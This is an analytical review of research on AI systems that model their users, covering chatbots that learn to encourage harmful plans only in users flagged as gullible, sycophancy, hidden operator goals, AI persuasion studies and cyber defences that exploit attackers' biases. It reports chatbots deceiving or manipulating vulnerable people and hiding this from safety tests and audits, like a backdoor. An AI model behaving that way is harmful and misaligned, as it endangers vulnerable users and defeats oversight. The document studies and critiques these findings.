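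At first, every simulated user in all four settings rewarded bad behaviour, so the chatbot gained nothing by distinguishing susceptible users from others. The false booking confirmations work on anyone who can't see the error, much like the bidders' false claims to a client who couldn't check them. The political replies vary from person to person only because each person has a different opinion for the chatbot to agree with.

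### Finding the 2 percent

Williams and colleagues then mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Vulnerable users rated harmful encouragement highly, while the others did the same for sound advice. The researchers also gave the chatbot notes on each user, as if from earlier conversations. The notes on vulnerable users included traits such as being gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and those on the others included traits such as making decisions independently.

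Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from these notes. It encouraged the vulnerable users' harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of vulnerable users fell.

In one comparison, the researchers showed a chatbot two versions of the same man, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was tempted to take some to stay awake at work. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, it told him to take the drug. When they described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, it praised him for staying clean and disputed that he needed it. Ten percent of the users in this chatbot's training population were vulnerable.

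Ratings invented for this report illustrate why training favours this selective policy. Suppose vulnerable users rate harmful replies 9 and honest ones 4, while other users rate harmful replies 2 and honest ones 8.

| Policy | Vulnerable users' rating | Other users' rating | Average if 2% are vulnerable | Average if 50% are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 | 6.0 |
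| Manipulates everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 | 5.5 |
| Manipulates only vulnerable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 | 8.5 |

The selective policy always has the highest average rating because it gives each group the reply that group rates best. With 2 percent vulnerable users, its average is only 0.10 higher than that of the honest policy. But if the chatbot can tell the groups apart, its ratings from the other users don't fall, so there are no bad ratings to move it back towards honesty.

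When only 2 percent of users are vulnerable, a chatbot without a partner model does best by being honest with everyone and would do very badly by manipulating everyone. It loses six points whenever it tries to manipulate a user who isn't vulnerable, whereas the hide-and-seek robot lost nothing by laying tracks that a pursuer couldn't see.

The model also has to be accurate. With these ratings, a harmful reply has the higher expected rating only if the chance that the user is vulnerable is above 6/11, or about 55 percent. To raise that chance from 2 percent to 55, a cue has to be about 59 times as common among vulnerable users as among others. A note that calls the user gullible easily meets that standard if, as in this experiment, only vulnerable users get such notes.

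Williams and colleagues also asked trained chatbots to write out their reasoning before replying. In the restaurant owner's case, the chatbot wrote that he depended on it for guidance and that it had to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back. More often, the written reasoning presented harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and caution that what a model writes may not reflect how it arrives at its reply. The written reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that the chatbot intends to deceive.

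### How much of a cue is enough?

Writing "gullible" in a user's notes makes the chatbot's task very easy. Williams and colleagues tested other versions, and harmful behaviour still emerged.

In one version, the researchers removed the notes but let the user's message reveal which kind of user was writing, and the chatbot learned faster than before. In another, the messages were hard to tell apart, and the chatbot struggled when it could reply only once, but not when the conversation continued for a second turn. The researchers also gave both kinds of user identical opening messages, so that only the rest of the conversation could reveal which kind each user was. The chatbot then behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of those with others.

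The last version kept the notes, but the groups differed only in their favourite colour. Vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target people who liked red faster than it had learned to target the gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the chatbot more careful at first.

The colour result shows that a chatbot can target users without theory of mind. Like the model that gives wrong answers to anyone called Alice, this chatbot needs only a feature that correlates with good ratings. It doesn't have to represent what a user believes, or why someone who likes red would want encouragement to gamble.

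All these checks used a population that was half vulnerable, which makes targeting much easier. With the invented ratings above, a chatbot that mistook 20 percent of ordinary users for vulnerable ones would get an average rating of 7.3 in that population, versus 6.0 for an honest chatbot. If only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, it would average 6.8, versus 7.9 for the honest chatbot. The checks therefore don't show that a chatbot could find a 2 percent minority from weak cues. Williams and colleagues expect the error rates to change with the share of vulnerable users.

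*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which the cues were weak. The researchers trained a chatbot on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these validation-seekers from zero to 50 percent, then tested the chatbot on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

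The chatbot became more likely to endorse any poster, rather than learning to single out the validation-seekers. Before training, it told about 34 percent of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong, and this rose by three to four points for every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers. Asking for honesty hardly helped. The rate rose 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the chatbot to tell them if they were wrong, compared with 13 for those who made no request. The chatbot could still tell the two kinds of poster apart as well as before, but it took a poster's side on weaker grounds.

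Zhang and colleagues found that a user's opening message predicted what the user wanted with only 63 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The chatbot also seldom tried challenging users during training, so it had little chance to learn that some of them preferred being challenged. Flattering everyone can earn a higher average rating than honesty if most users only mildly dislike flattery. For example, if a quarter of users were vulnerable and the others rated flattery 7 instead of 2 in the table above, flattery would average 7.5 and honesty 7.0.

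When Zhang and colleagues let the chatbot see each user's goal during training, it did learn to target validation-seekers. It endorsed at least 96 percent of them whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than before training. A meaningless tag that marked the user's type didn't produce targeting, although favourite colour had done so in the earlier experiment. But they tested the tag only once, and the training settled into a different pattern of rewards, so it is unclear whether an arbitrary label is enough.

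A chatbot can also target people without extra training if its operator gives it a goal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) first asked 15 models which of two options they would recommend to a customer, then told them to promote the other one, in an instruction hidden from the customer. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant recommended the refund 20 times out of 20 without the instruction, but when told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

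Fourteen of the models promoted the operator's option, and twelve used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted it in at most 2.1 percent of replies. Among the nine open models, the instruction raised the share of replies that pushed the option from 14 to 54 percent. To measure targeting, Jiang and colleagues compared each vulnerable customer with one who said the opposite, such as that money was no issue. The instruction raised exploitation of the customer's situation by 10 percentage points more for customers short of money than for their counterparts, and by 7 points more for anxious customers, so most of the pushing was ordinary salesmanship. The customers were written messages rather than real people, so these figures don't show whether exploiting their troubles would have changed anyone's decision.

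### Why safety training and benchmarks missed it

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harmful behaviour. One was to add examples from public safety datasets to every round of training. This did little to prevent it in the therapy chatbot, even when the safety examples made up 75 percent of the training data, probably because they don't contain the cues that mark a vulnerable user. A chatbot can therefore learn to give safe replies to these examples and keep giving harmful replies to gullible patients.

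Williams and colleagues also had a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it considered harmful before the chatbot trained on them. They tried several versions, including a judge with a written list of principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline ones.

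In the booking setting, filtering led the chatbot to stop claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead steer people away from booking. The judge could see the tool's error and had been instructed to treat hiding such errors as deception, but it still let many of these conversations through. Someone persuaded not to travel may never learn that the booking tool was broken, whereas a user falsely told that a flight was booked would eventually notice the missing reservation.

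The trained chatbots also looked normal on standard tests. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test measures whether the model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one. The other measures whether its feedback on a poem or an argument is kinder when the user claims to like the piece. Chatbots trained only on vulnerable users often scored about the same as the original model. When 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the differences disappeared. Adding safety data improved some scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer.

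Quiz questions contain no sign that the user is gullible, so they don't trigger misbehaviour in a selective chatbot. Williams and colleagues compare this selective behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain input. Attackers usually plant backdoors on purpose, but this one came from the ratings. Reading a sample of real conversations might not reveal it either. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

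A better test would compare the chatbot's replies to pairs of users who differ only in the suspected cue, as with the two restaurant owners. But the auditor has to know which cue to vary, and few auditors would think of favourite colour. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting replies to the kinds of input used in training, though usually only the developer has those inputs.

### What simulated users can't show

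All the users in the experiment were simulated. In most settings, the model that rated the replies was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model the chatbot started from, which may have made high ratings easier to get than they would be from a person. Williams and colleagues say their argument requires only a small minority of real users to rate replies this way. That seems plausible, but the notes also made this minority unusually easy to find. Real users may reveal less about themselves, or their reactions to encouragement may change from day to day.

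The main model was also small, with 8 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion, but the leading systems of 2026 are far more capable. A more capable model might recognise vulnerable users from weaker cues. It might also resist the training better, and the experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

The closest real case is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday.

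The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before release, the model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage of its review, and it released the update because those users' reactions were positive.

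The episode supports the simulations' findings that rewarding approval can make a model too agreeable and that ordinary tests can miss the change, but it doesn't show that the model had learned whom to manipulate. OpenAI describes a general shift, which looks more like Zhang and colleagues' lowered bar than like selective targeting. It also says that memory of earlier conversations made ChatGPT more sycophantic in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. A test that averages over users could easily miss a small targeted group, such as 2 percent of users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so 2 percent would be 10 million people.

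### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

Experiments on persuasion give better evidence from real people about what a partner model adds. They measure how much it helps to know something about the person being persuaded, and a deceiver also has to choose what to say to a particular person. Persuasion need not be deceptive, though, since a chatbot can change somebody's mind with true statements and good arguments.

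Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate social and political questions online for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

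GPT-4 with personal data had 81 percent higher odds of increasing a participant's agreement than a human opponent without it. This widely quoted figure combines the effect of having the data with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Without the data, GPT-4's odds were 22 percent higher than a human's, although that difference could be due to chance. Dividing the first odds ratio (1.812) by the second (1.219) gives 1.49, so the data itself raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 49 percent.

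The original article reported this advantage as statistically significant (P = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report in *Author Correction* that this was a calculation error and the correct value is 0.07. The plausible effect ranges from a 3 percent reduction in the odds to a 128 percent increase. Salvi and colleagues now say the comparison can't establish that personal data helped. Researchers also still misstate what the 81 percent measures. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, cites it as the advantage over a persuader without personal data.

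Much larger experiments found that personalising arguments made them slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain each talked to one of 19 language models about political issues. The researchers tried three ways of personalising the arguments. One added the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it to the model's instructions. Another trained the model on conversations labelled with this information and nine facts about each person. The third used all this information to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive.

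Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of the effect. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive.

These two results are compatible. If people's opinions have a standard deviation of about 25 points, a shift of 0.43 points corresponds to roughly 3 percent higher odds, which is well within Salvi and colleagues' corrected range. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, too few to distinguish a 3 percent effect from a 50 percent effect.

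The benefit may also really have been larger in the debates. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its choice of arguments mattered more. The models in the British experiments could make many more points, and one of them averaged over 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information. A chatbot that can offer every argument benefits less from information about which one suits its listener, like a hider that can lay every false signal at once.

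*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the volume of text affects persuasion. AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching, so whatever it inferred about its listeners was not enough by itself to give it an advantage.

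But a chatbot can also learn about a person from the conversation itself. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that AI conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. Some of that is probably because a conversation contains more arguments, but the AI can also respond to what the person says. Their 0.43 points is the effect of adding background data to a chatbot that can already respond in this way, so it doesn't measure the value of everything the chatbot learns about the person.

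In other research, personalised messages have often done better than generic ones. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion* calls this a common theme, but notes that some researchers target demographics and others personality or morals. These may not be equally useful, since knowing that a person is 40 and has a degree is little help in predicting which argument will work, and a description of their personality may help more.

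Other experiments have found no benefit from personalisation. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested whether letters from an imagined future would increase parents' support for climate policies or their willingness to donate. Personalising the letters didn't help, but the generic letters had no significant effect either, so there may have been little for personal details to strengthen.

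Susceptibility may also change too quickly for background data to capture. In *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), people's compliance varied with how the AI framed its message, and appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. If a person is easy to manipulate only when rushed, a chatbot would learn more from signs of haste than from the person's age.

These experiments also test only one use of a partner model, tailoring arguments. The researchers told the AI to persuade everybody, and it faced no penalty for failing. The therapy chatbot gained by choosing whom to manipulate, because the wrong choice earned a bad rating. A small benefit from tailoring arguments therefore doesn't mean that the benefit from finding susceptible people would also be small. A fraudster who risks exposure with every attempt might gain a lot from knowing whom to avoid.

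Most of the experiments also measured opinions, which may be a poor guide to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI persuaded some of them to sign real petitions and give money to charity. The AI's effects on people's opinions didn't correlate with its effects on their actions. Providing information changed opinions, but there was no evidence that it drove the actions. Personal data could matter more or less when the aim is to get somebody's money than when it is to change their opinion.

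### When persuasion involves deception

Persuasive chatbots sometimes make false claims. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 percent of the chatbots' claims as accurate, and the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one GPT-4o model was told to persuade with information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

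The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. So, at least for political opinions, a long list of plausible facts seems to persuade about as well without lies as with them.

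Hiding a motive may have a larger effect. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advised people while pursuing a hidden objective. GPT-4o increased the odds that people would choose the worse option five- to eightfold, and they still rated it as helpful.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested what happens when people learn that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. In the experiment, 1,500 people in Britain talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for a position and hide its intent to persuade. A label identifying it as AI made little difference. Showing people the instructions, including the one about concealment, made the chatbot less persuasive. Part of its influence therefore seems to have depended on hiding its purpose, which it could do in the same way with everyone.

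## Cyber defences that exploit human attackers' errors of judgment

In the persuasion experiments, background facts about a person made an AI only slightly more convincing. The defenders of a computer network can learn more about the person they want to deceive, because they can record what an intruder does. Several research teams have tried to use such records to choose which false signals to show an attacker. These deceptions exploit errors of judgment that psychologists have found in people generally.

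### A warning that may be false

Security staff can't watch every computer at once, but a false warning can make an intruder think staff are watching a computer when they aren't. Cranford, Tambe and colleagues tested such warnings in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (2021), using an online game called the Insider Attack Game. The player is an employee who steals data from six computers, while two simulated security analysts watch one computer each. Every computer shows the points for a successful attack, the penalty for a failed one, and how often an analyst watches it.

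After the player picks a computer, a message may warn that an analyst is watching it. The player then attacks or withdraws. An attack succeeds only if no analyst is watching, and withdrawing scores zero. Players make 100 such choices, in four rounds of 25, and earn two cents a point. The players were ordinary online workers, not hackers.

An algorithm called peSSE (Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium with Persuasion) decides when to bluff. Its designers built it for perfectly rational attackers. It always sends a warning when an analyst is watching. When nobody is watching, it sends a false one with this probability:

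P(warning | unwatched) = (penalty × *m* / reward) / (1 − *m*)

Here *m* is the chance that an analyst is watching. One computer in the game has a reward of 5, a penalty of 5 and an *m* of 0.36, so when no analyst is watching, the chance of a false warning is 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56. In 100 visits, a player would see about 36 true warnings and 36 false ones. An attack after a warning is therefore as likely to gain five points as to lose five, so it is worth zero on average, the same as withdrawing. The algorithm assumes that an attacker will withdraw when the two options are worth the same.

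Across all the computers, a warning appears about two thirds of the time, so perfectly rational players would attack on only a third of trials, but people attacked on 79 percent. They attacked after more than 70 percent of warnings, and telling them how often the warnings were false made no significant difference. The bluffs had some effect, since players who never saw warnings attacked 98 percent of the time.

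Cranford and colleagues attribute the gap to the limits of human rationality, but attacking after a warning did not lower players' scores on average. A player who always attacked the computer in the example would succeed 64 times in 100 and fail 36 times, scoring 140 points. A player who obeyed every warning would attack 28 times and always succeed, also scoring 140 points. This is consistent with the experiment, in which total scores did not differ between players who saw warnings and players who didn't.

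So the algorithm's prediction fails partly because it relies on how people settle a tie. A defender could remove the tie by bluffing less. If the chance of a false warning fell from 0.56 to 0.4, an attack after a warning would lose about 0.8 points on average. Some people might still attack, but that would be a mistake. Real insiders also risk their jobs, a risk the game leaves out.

### How past attacks shape the next one

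To predict what players would do, the researchers used instance-based learning, a theory in which people judge an option by remembering how similar choices turned out. A remembered outcome counts for more if it is recent, if it has happened often, and if the situation was like the present one. Leaving out a term for random noise, the model's formulas amount to:

weight = similarity × (the sum of 1/√*t* over each time it happened)

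expected value = the sum of (weight × outcome) / the sum of the weights

Here *t* is the time since the event, which is counted in trials below. When the player is deciding whether to attack, similarity depends only on the warning. Similarity is 1 if both situations had a warning or both had none, and about 0.08 otherwise. The model attacks if the expected value is above zero.

Suppose a player has just received a warning and remembers three earlier attacks.

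| Remembered attack | Outcome | Trials ago | 1/√*t* | Similarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a warning | +8 | 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| With no warning | +6 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| After a warning | −5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

The expected value is (4.00 + 0.36 − 5.00) / 1.56, or about −0.4. The recent loss outweighs the older win, so the model withdraws.

But people also remember what they expected to happen. Just before the last attack, the same formula would have given an expected value of about +7.8. If the model stores that value as another memory with a weight of 1, the expected value rises from −0.4 to about +2.8, and the model attacks. Cranford and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to hold on to a belief despite contrary evidence. *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (Cranford, Gonzalez and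 colleagues, 2020) reports that a version of the model without stored expectations attacked only about 49 percent of the time.

The full model matches people's average rate of attack and the spread between cautious and reckless players. This match is weaker evidence for the model than a correct prediction made in advance would be, because the researchers revised the model after seeing how people played. The model also underestimated the attack rate of players who knew how often warnings were false.

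### Choosing when to bluff

A defender can turn this general model into a partner model of one attacker by running it alongside that person. After each trial, the researchers replace the model's choice and outcome with the person's own. They can't observe what the person expected, so they infer it. If the model expected a win but the person withdrew, they change the stored expectation to a loss.

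With these corrections, the model predicted between 86 and 91 percent of people's choices, depending on the round. However, people attacked 79 percent of the time, so a program that always predicted an attack would have been that accurate without using anyone's history. Predicting each person's usual choice would have been more accurate still, since almost half the players attacked more than 95 percent of the time.

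Cranford and colleagues used the model's predictions in a scheme that can deceive an attacker into either attacking or holding back. If an analyst is watching the chosen computer, the scheme shows or withholds the warning, whichever makes an attack more likely, in order to catch the attacker. If nobody is watching, it does whichever makes an attack less likely.

The researchers tested this scheme only in simulation. It reduced attacks by 2.7 percent on average compared with people playing against peSSE, and shifted some of the remaining attacks to watched computers. The simulated attacker was the same kind of model that the defender used to predict it, which is close to the most favourable test possible for a partner model. The researchers concede that the scheme was not substantially better than fixed schemes that also deceive in both directions. Most of the benefit may therefore come from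 sometimes withholding a true warning, which a defender can do without knowing anything about the attacker.

A simpler personalised scheme did face people. Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, divided the game into blocks of ten trials. In each block, the defender either sends only true warnings or bluffs at the peSSE rate. Honest blocks let some attackers through, but they also punish anyone who ignores a warning, which should make later bluffs more believable. With the researchers' settings, the next block is honest if:

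10 × (1 − *P*) < *r* × *D*

*P* is the estimated chance that this player attacks after a warning, based on their history, with recent choices counting for more. *r* is the number of trials left after the block, and *D* is how much an honest block should reduce the player's willingness to attack. If *P* is 0.6 and 70 trials remain, an honest block is worthwhile if it reduces that willingness by more than about 6 percentage points. With 20 trials left, the reduction must exceed 20 points, because there is less time to benefit from the restored trust.

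The scheme made players somewhat more likely to heed warnings. But the honest blocks gave them more chances to attack unwatched computers safely, so the defender did only marginally better than with peSSE, although the model had predicted a much larger improvement. About 44 percent of the 99 players attacked at least 95 percent of the time, and many of them said they ignored the warnings. For a player who always attacks, *P* is 1 and the left side of the rule is zero, so the rule counts no loss from honesty. The scheme therefore kept sending these players true warnings, which they also ignored.

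Cranford and colleagues argue that the scheme worked on the other 56 percent, whose behaviour closely matched the model's predictions. But they separated the two groups by how often people attacked, so this group was bound to attack less. A fair comparison would also exclude the most frequent attackers from the players who had faced peSSE, almost half of whom attacked more than 95 percent of the time. Players in the new experiment were also paid less, at one cent a point compared with two in the earlier one.

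Even the marginal improvement may not come from personalisation. Every player started with an honest block, and the drop in attacks appeared immediately afterwards, before the scheme adapted to anybody. A fixed schedule that starts honestly and bluffs later might have done just as well, but the researchers didn't test one. For attackers who ignore warnings, the researchers suggest moving the analysts to the computers those attackers prefer. That would also use a partner model, but to catch the attacker rather than choose a lie.

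In Cranford, Ou and colleagues' *Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity* (2023), attackers sometimes missed a warning or saw one that the defender hadn't sent. The researchers adjusted the rate of bluffing to allow for these mistakes, but had to revise their model when people's behaviour changed in a different direction from its prediction. The model may therefore be accurate only in conditions close to those in which it was developed.

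### Sensors and triggers

The largest effort to exploit attackers' psychology is ReSCIND, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began in 2023 and planned to run for 45 months. According to IARPA's *ReSCIND* page, it aims to make attackers waste time and effort. The contractors develop bias sensors, which use an attacker's behaviour to estimate which errors of judgment they are prone to, and triggers, which are network features that provoke a particular error. Combining the two should produce a defence that adapts automatically.

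*A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (Hitaj, Denker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a defence could combine sensors that detect a bias with triggers that exploit it. Suppose an intruder has got partway into a system by guessing passwords and is now stuck, but keeps guessing despite the risk of detection. A sensor might register this as a sign of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The defence would then deploy a trigger that exploits loss aversion.

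One experiment tested only a way to trigger an error of judgment in attackers. At two hacking conferences, players had to break into a website with one vulnerable page and one safe page. Some players saw system logs that mentioned the safe page much more often than the vulnerable one, which might make the safe page seem the more promising target. The logs had no significant effect on which page players tried first.

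The researchers then compared how long players spent on each page. In one of the two versions of the challenge, players at the smaller conference stayed on safe pages for an average of 31 seconds with the misleading logs and 10 seconds without them (p = 0.016). This is weak evidence because only 16 people took part there, and the p-value is what we would expect if the analysis had counted each person's repeated visits as independent observations. With 16 independent observations, the same test statistic would give a p-value of about 0.026. At the larger conference, the logs instead reduced the time players spent on vulnerable pages. Hitaj and colleagues call some of their results counterintuitive and suspect that factors they didn't control influenced them.

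### The GAMBiT exercises

GAMBiT, a ReSCIND project led by researchers from Raytheon, the Bulls Run Group and several universities, ran a more realistic test. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 61 people who had passed a hacking test two eight-hour days each to break into a simulated company's network and steal data. The network had 38 virtual machines, 13 of which formed the only complete route to the most valuable data.

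The exercises ran in three rounds. The 19 people in the first round (July to September 2024) and the 22 in the third (February to March 2025) faced a network with triggers. The 20 in the second round (November to December 2024) were a control group and faced the same network without triggers.

People met these five triggers most often. The counts fit a group of 19, so they appear to come from the first round.

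| Error of judgment | Trigger | People who interacted with it, out of those who met it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | A note with login details that offer a quick but risky way in | 12 of 17 |
| Base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is) | Accounts with administrators' names but not their powers | 9 of 13 |
| Availability bias (relying on what comes easily to mind) | Files with eye-catching names | 6 of 10 |
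| Confirmation bias and sunk cost | A command altered to close the attacker's session | 8 of 14 |
| Sunk cost (persisting because of effort already spent) | A password-protected decoy | 10 of 18 |

The control group got further into the network than either group that faced triggers, with a p-value of 0.0495. This is barely below the usual threshold of 0.05, and slightly different results for one or two people could have raised it above the threshold. The measure could also show little difference between groups, because most people never got past the second of its twelve levels.

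The evidence that the triggers diverted attackers is stronger. In the control group, 67.8 percent of commands went to machines on the true attack path, compared with 49.5 percent in the third round (p = 0.003), a large difference of roughly one standard deviation. Results also varied almost twice as much among people who faced the triggers, so some may have wasted a lot of effort and others little.

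The third main result was that attackers who faced triggers set off more intrusion alerts on one important machine (p = 0.038). According to *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025), which describes the data, the researchers expanded the alert system's rules for the third round. This might explain the result, since more rules would produce more alerts even if people behaved the same way, unless the analysis allowed for the change. If we correct for three main results by requiring a p-value below 0.017, only the difference in commands remains significant.

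Some of the triggers had no clear effect individually. People who encountered the fake administrator accounts took about as long to try to gain extra privileges as people who didn't, and the altered command did not lead to more repeated logins. The login note had the clearest effect. People who faced the triggers directed a much larger share of their attack techniques at the machine with the note.

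The rounds took place months apart, so differences between them may have causes other than the triggers. Steady change over time can't easily explain the difference in depth, since the control round came between the two rounds with triggers. It could more easily affect the comparison of commands, which used only the second and third rounds. But the researchers recruited the participants in those two rounds from the same pool, which makes a difference in skill less likely.

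Even if the triggers caused the difference, they may not have worked by exploiting biases. The control network had nothing in place of the triggers. A file that seems to contain passwords would probably distract a rational attacker too, because trying a password takes little effort and might work. To show that exploiting biases matters, the researchers would have to compare the triggers with an equal number of decoys that don't target a particular bias.

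### What the sensors measured

GAMBiT also built software to infer each attacker's biases. A language model first translates intrusion alerts into attack techniques from a standard list. A theory-of-mind defender agent then compares the attacker's behaviour with five imaginary attackers, each with one bias, and estimates how well each one fits. In principle, the agent could use these models to predict the attacker's response to a trigger before deploying it.

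The agent's estimates may be unreliable because of the rules it uses to recognise biases. It raises its estimate of base-rate neglect if an attacker abandons an action after it fails, and its estimate of confirmation bias if the attacker keeps trying an action that usually fails, so an attacker who keeps failing looks biased either way. The agent also scales its five estimates to add up to 1 before using them, so even an attacker with no biases would appear to have some. It counts an interest in accounts called "admin" as availability bias, although Beltz and colleagues acknowledge that targeting such accounts can be rational.

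The sensor and the trigger for loss aversion also seem to be based on conflicting assumptions. The sensor is based on the assumption that loss-averse attackers avoid actions that might expose them, but the trigger is based on the assumption that they will use the login details in the note straight away, despite the greater risk of detection, because the safer method would feel like a loss of time. A defence that used this sensor to decide who should see the note might show it to the attackers least likely to fall for it.

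A separate set of sensors detects how people respond to particular triggers, for example by checking whether someone tests an account's permissions before trying to use them. This method is more direct, but it works only after the person has encountered the trigger. The response could help the defender choose the next trigger.

The exercises didn't use any of these sensors to control the deception. The researchers placed the triggers in advance, and everyone in a round faced the same network. After the first round, the researchers moved some triggers to busier parts of the network in response to how attackers behaved in general. Beltz and colleagues leave adaptive triggers and personalised models to future work. GAMBiT therefore tested a generic deception, and its results can't show how much a model of the individual attacker would add.

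The table of triggers suggests that using a sensor to choose a trigger for each attacker might add little. Suppose each trigger catches people at the rate shown there, from 56 to 71 percent, and that falling for one makes a person no more or less likely to fall for another. A defender who could plant only one trigger would catch 71 percent of attackers with the best one. A perfect sensor that chose the right trigger for each person would raise that to 99 percent, but planting all five triggers without a sensor would also catch 99 percent. In practice, the same people probably tend to fall for several triggers, which would lower the 99 percent in both cases.

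As in the hide-and-seek simulation, a defender that uses every false signal at once doesn't need a model of the attacker, unless the extra signals arouse suspicion. GAMBiT's fake administrator accounts already outnumbered the administrator accounts one would expect on a network of that size.

### Who is susceptible?

Personalised triggers are worthwhile only if attackers differ in ways that a defender can detect. Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, looked for such differences among 33 participants in GAMBiT's second and third rounds. Before the exercise, participants answered questionnaires about reflective thinking, risk-taking and resistance to being swayed by how choices are worded. The researchers compared the scores with how often each person used each of eleven categories of attack technique.

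The presence of triggers in the network did not significantly predict which techniques people used (p = 0.189), but their questionnaire scores did. For example, among people who scored one standard deviation higher on reflective thinking, the ratio of moves between machines to network scans was about 2.3 times as high. Kim and colleagues conclude that individual psychology may influence tactics more than the triggers do.

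The comparison is uneven, though, because the analysis let each questionnaire score affect each category of technique differently but tested only whether the triggers changed a person's overall level of activity. If the triggers led people to use some techniques more and others less, this test could easily miss it. The test also ignored which machines people acted on, so the result doesn't contradict Beltz and colleagues' finding that the triggers drew commands away from the attack path. With only 16 people in the group that faced triggers, the test could also have missed a moderate effect.

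The evidence for the questionnaires is also weaker than it looks. The counts varied much more than the statistical model allows. This normally makes p-values too small, although Kim and colleagues say it makes their tests more cautious. A common rough correction divides each test statistic by the amount of excess variation, which was 3.64. After that correction, reflective thinking and one of the two wording scales would still be significant, but risk-taking and the other wording scale would not.

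Charles River Analytics, another ReSCIND contractor, makes a much stronger claim. In the company's *How cyberpsychology is shaping the future of cyber defense*, lead researcher Sean Guarino says that each of its five studies showed that it could "effectively discern" people susceptible to biases, and manipulate them. He adds that the approach might also work on AI attackers. The company published this account of its own $6.1 million contract while looking for a larger programme to continue the work.

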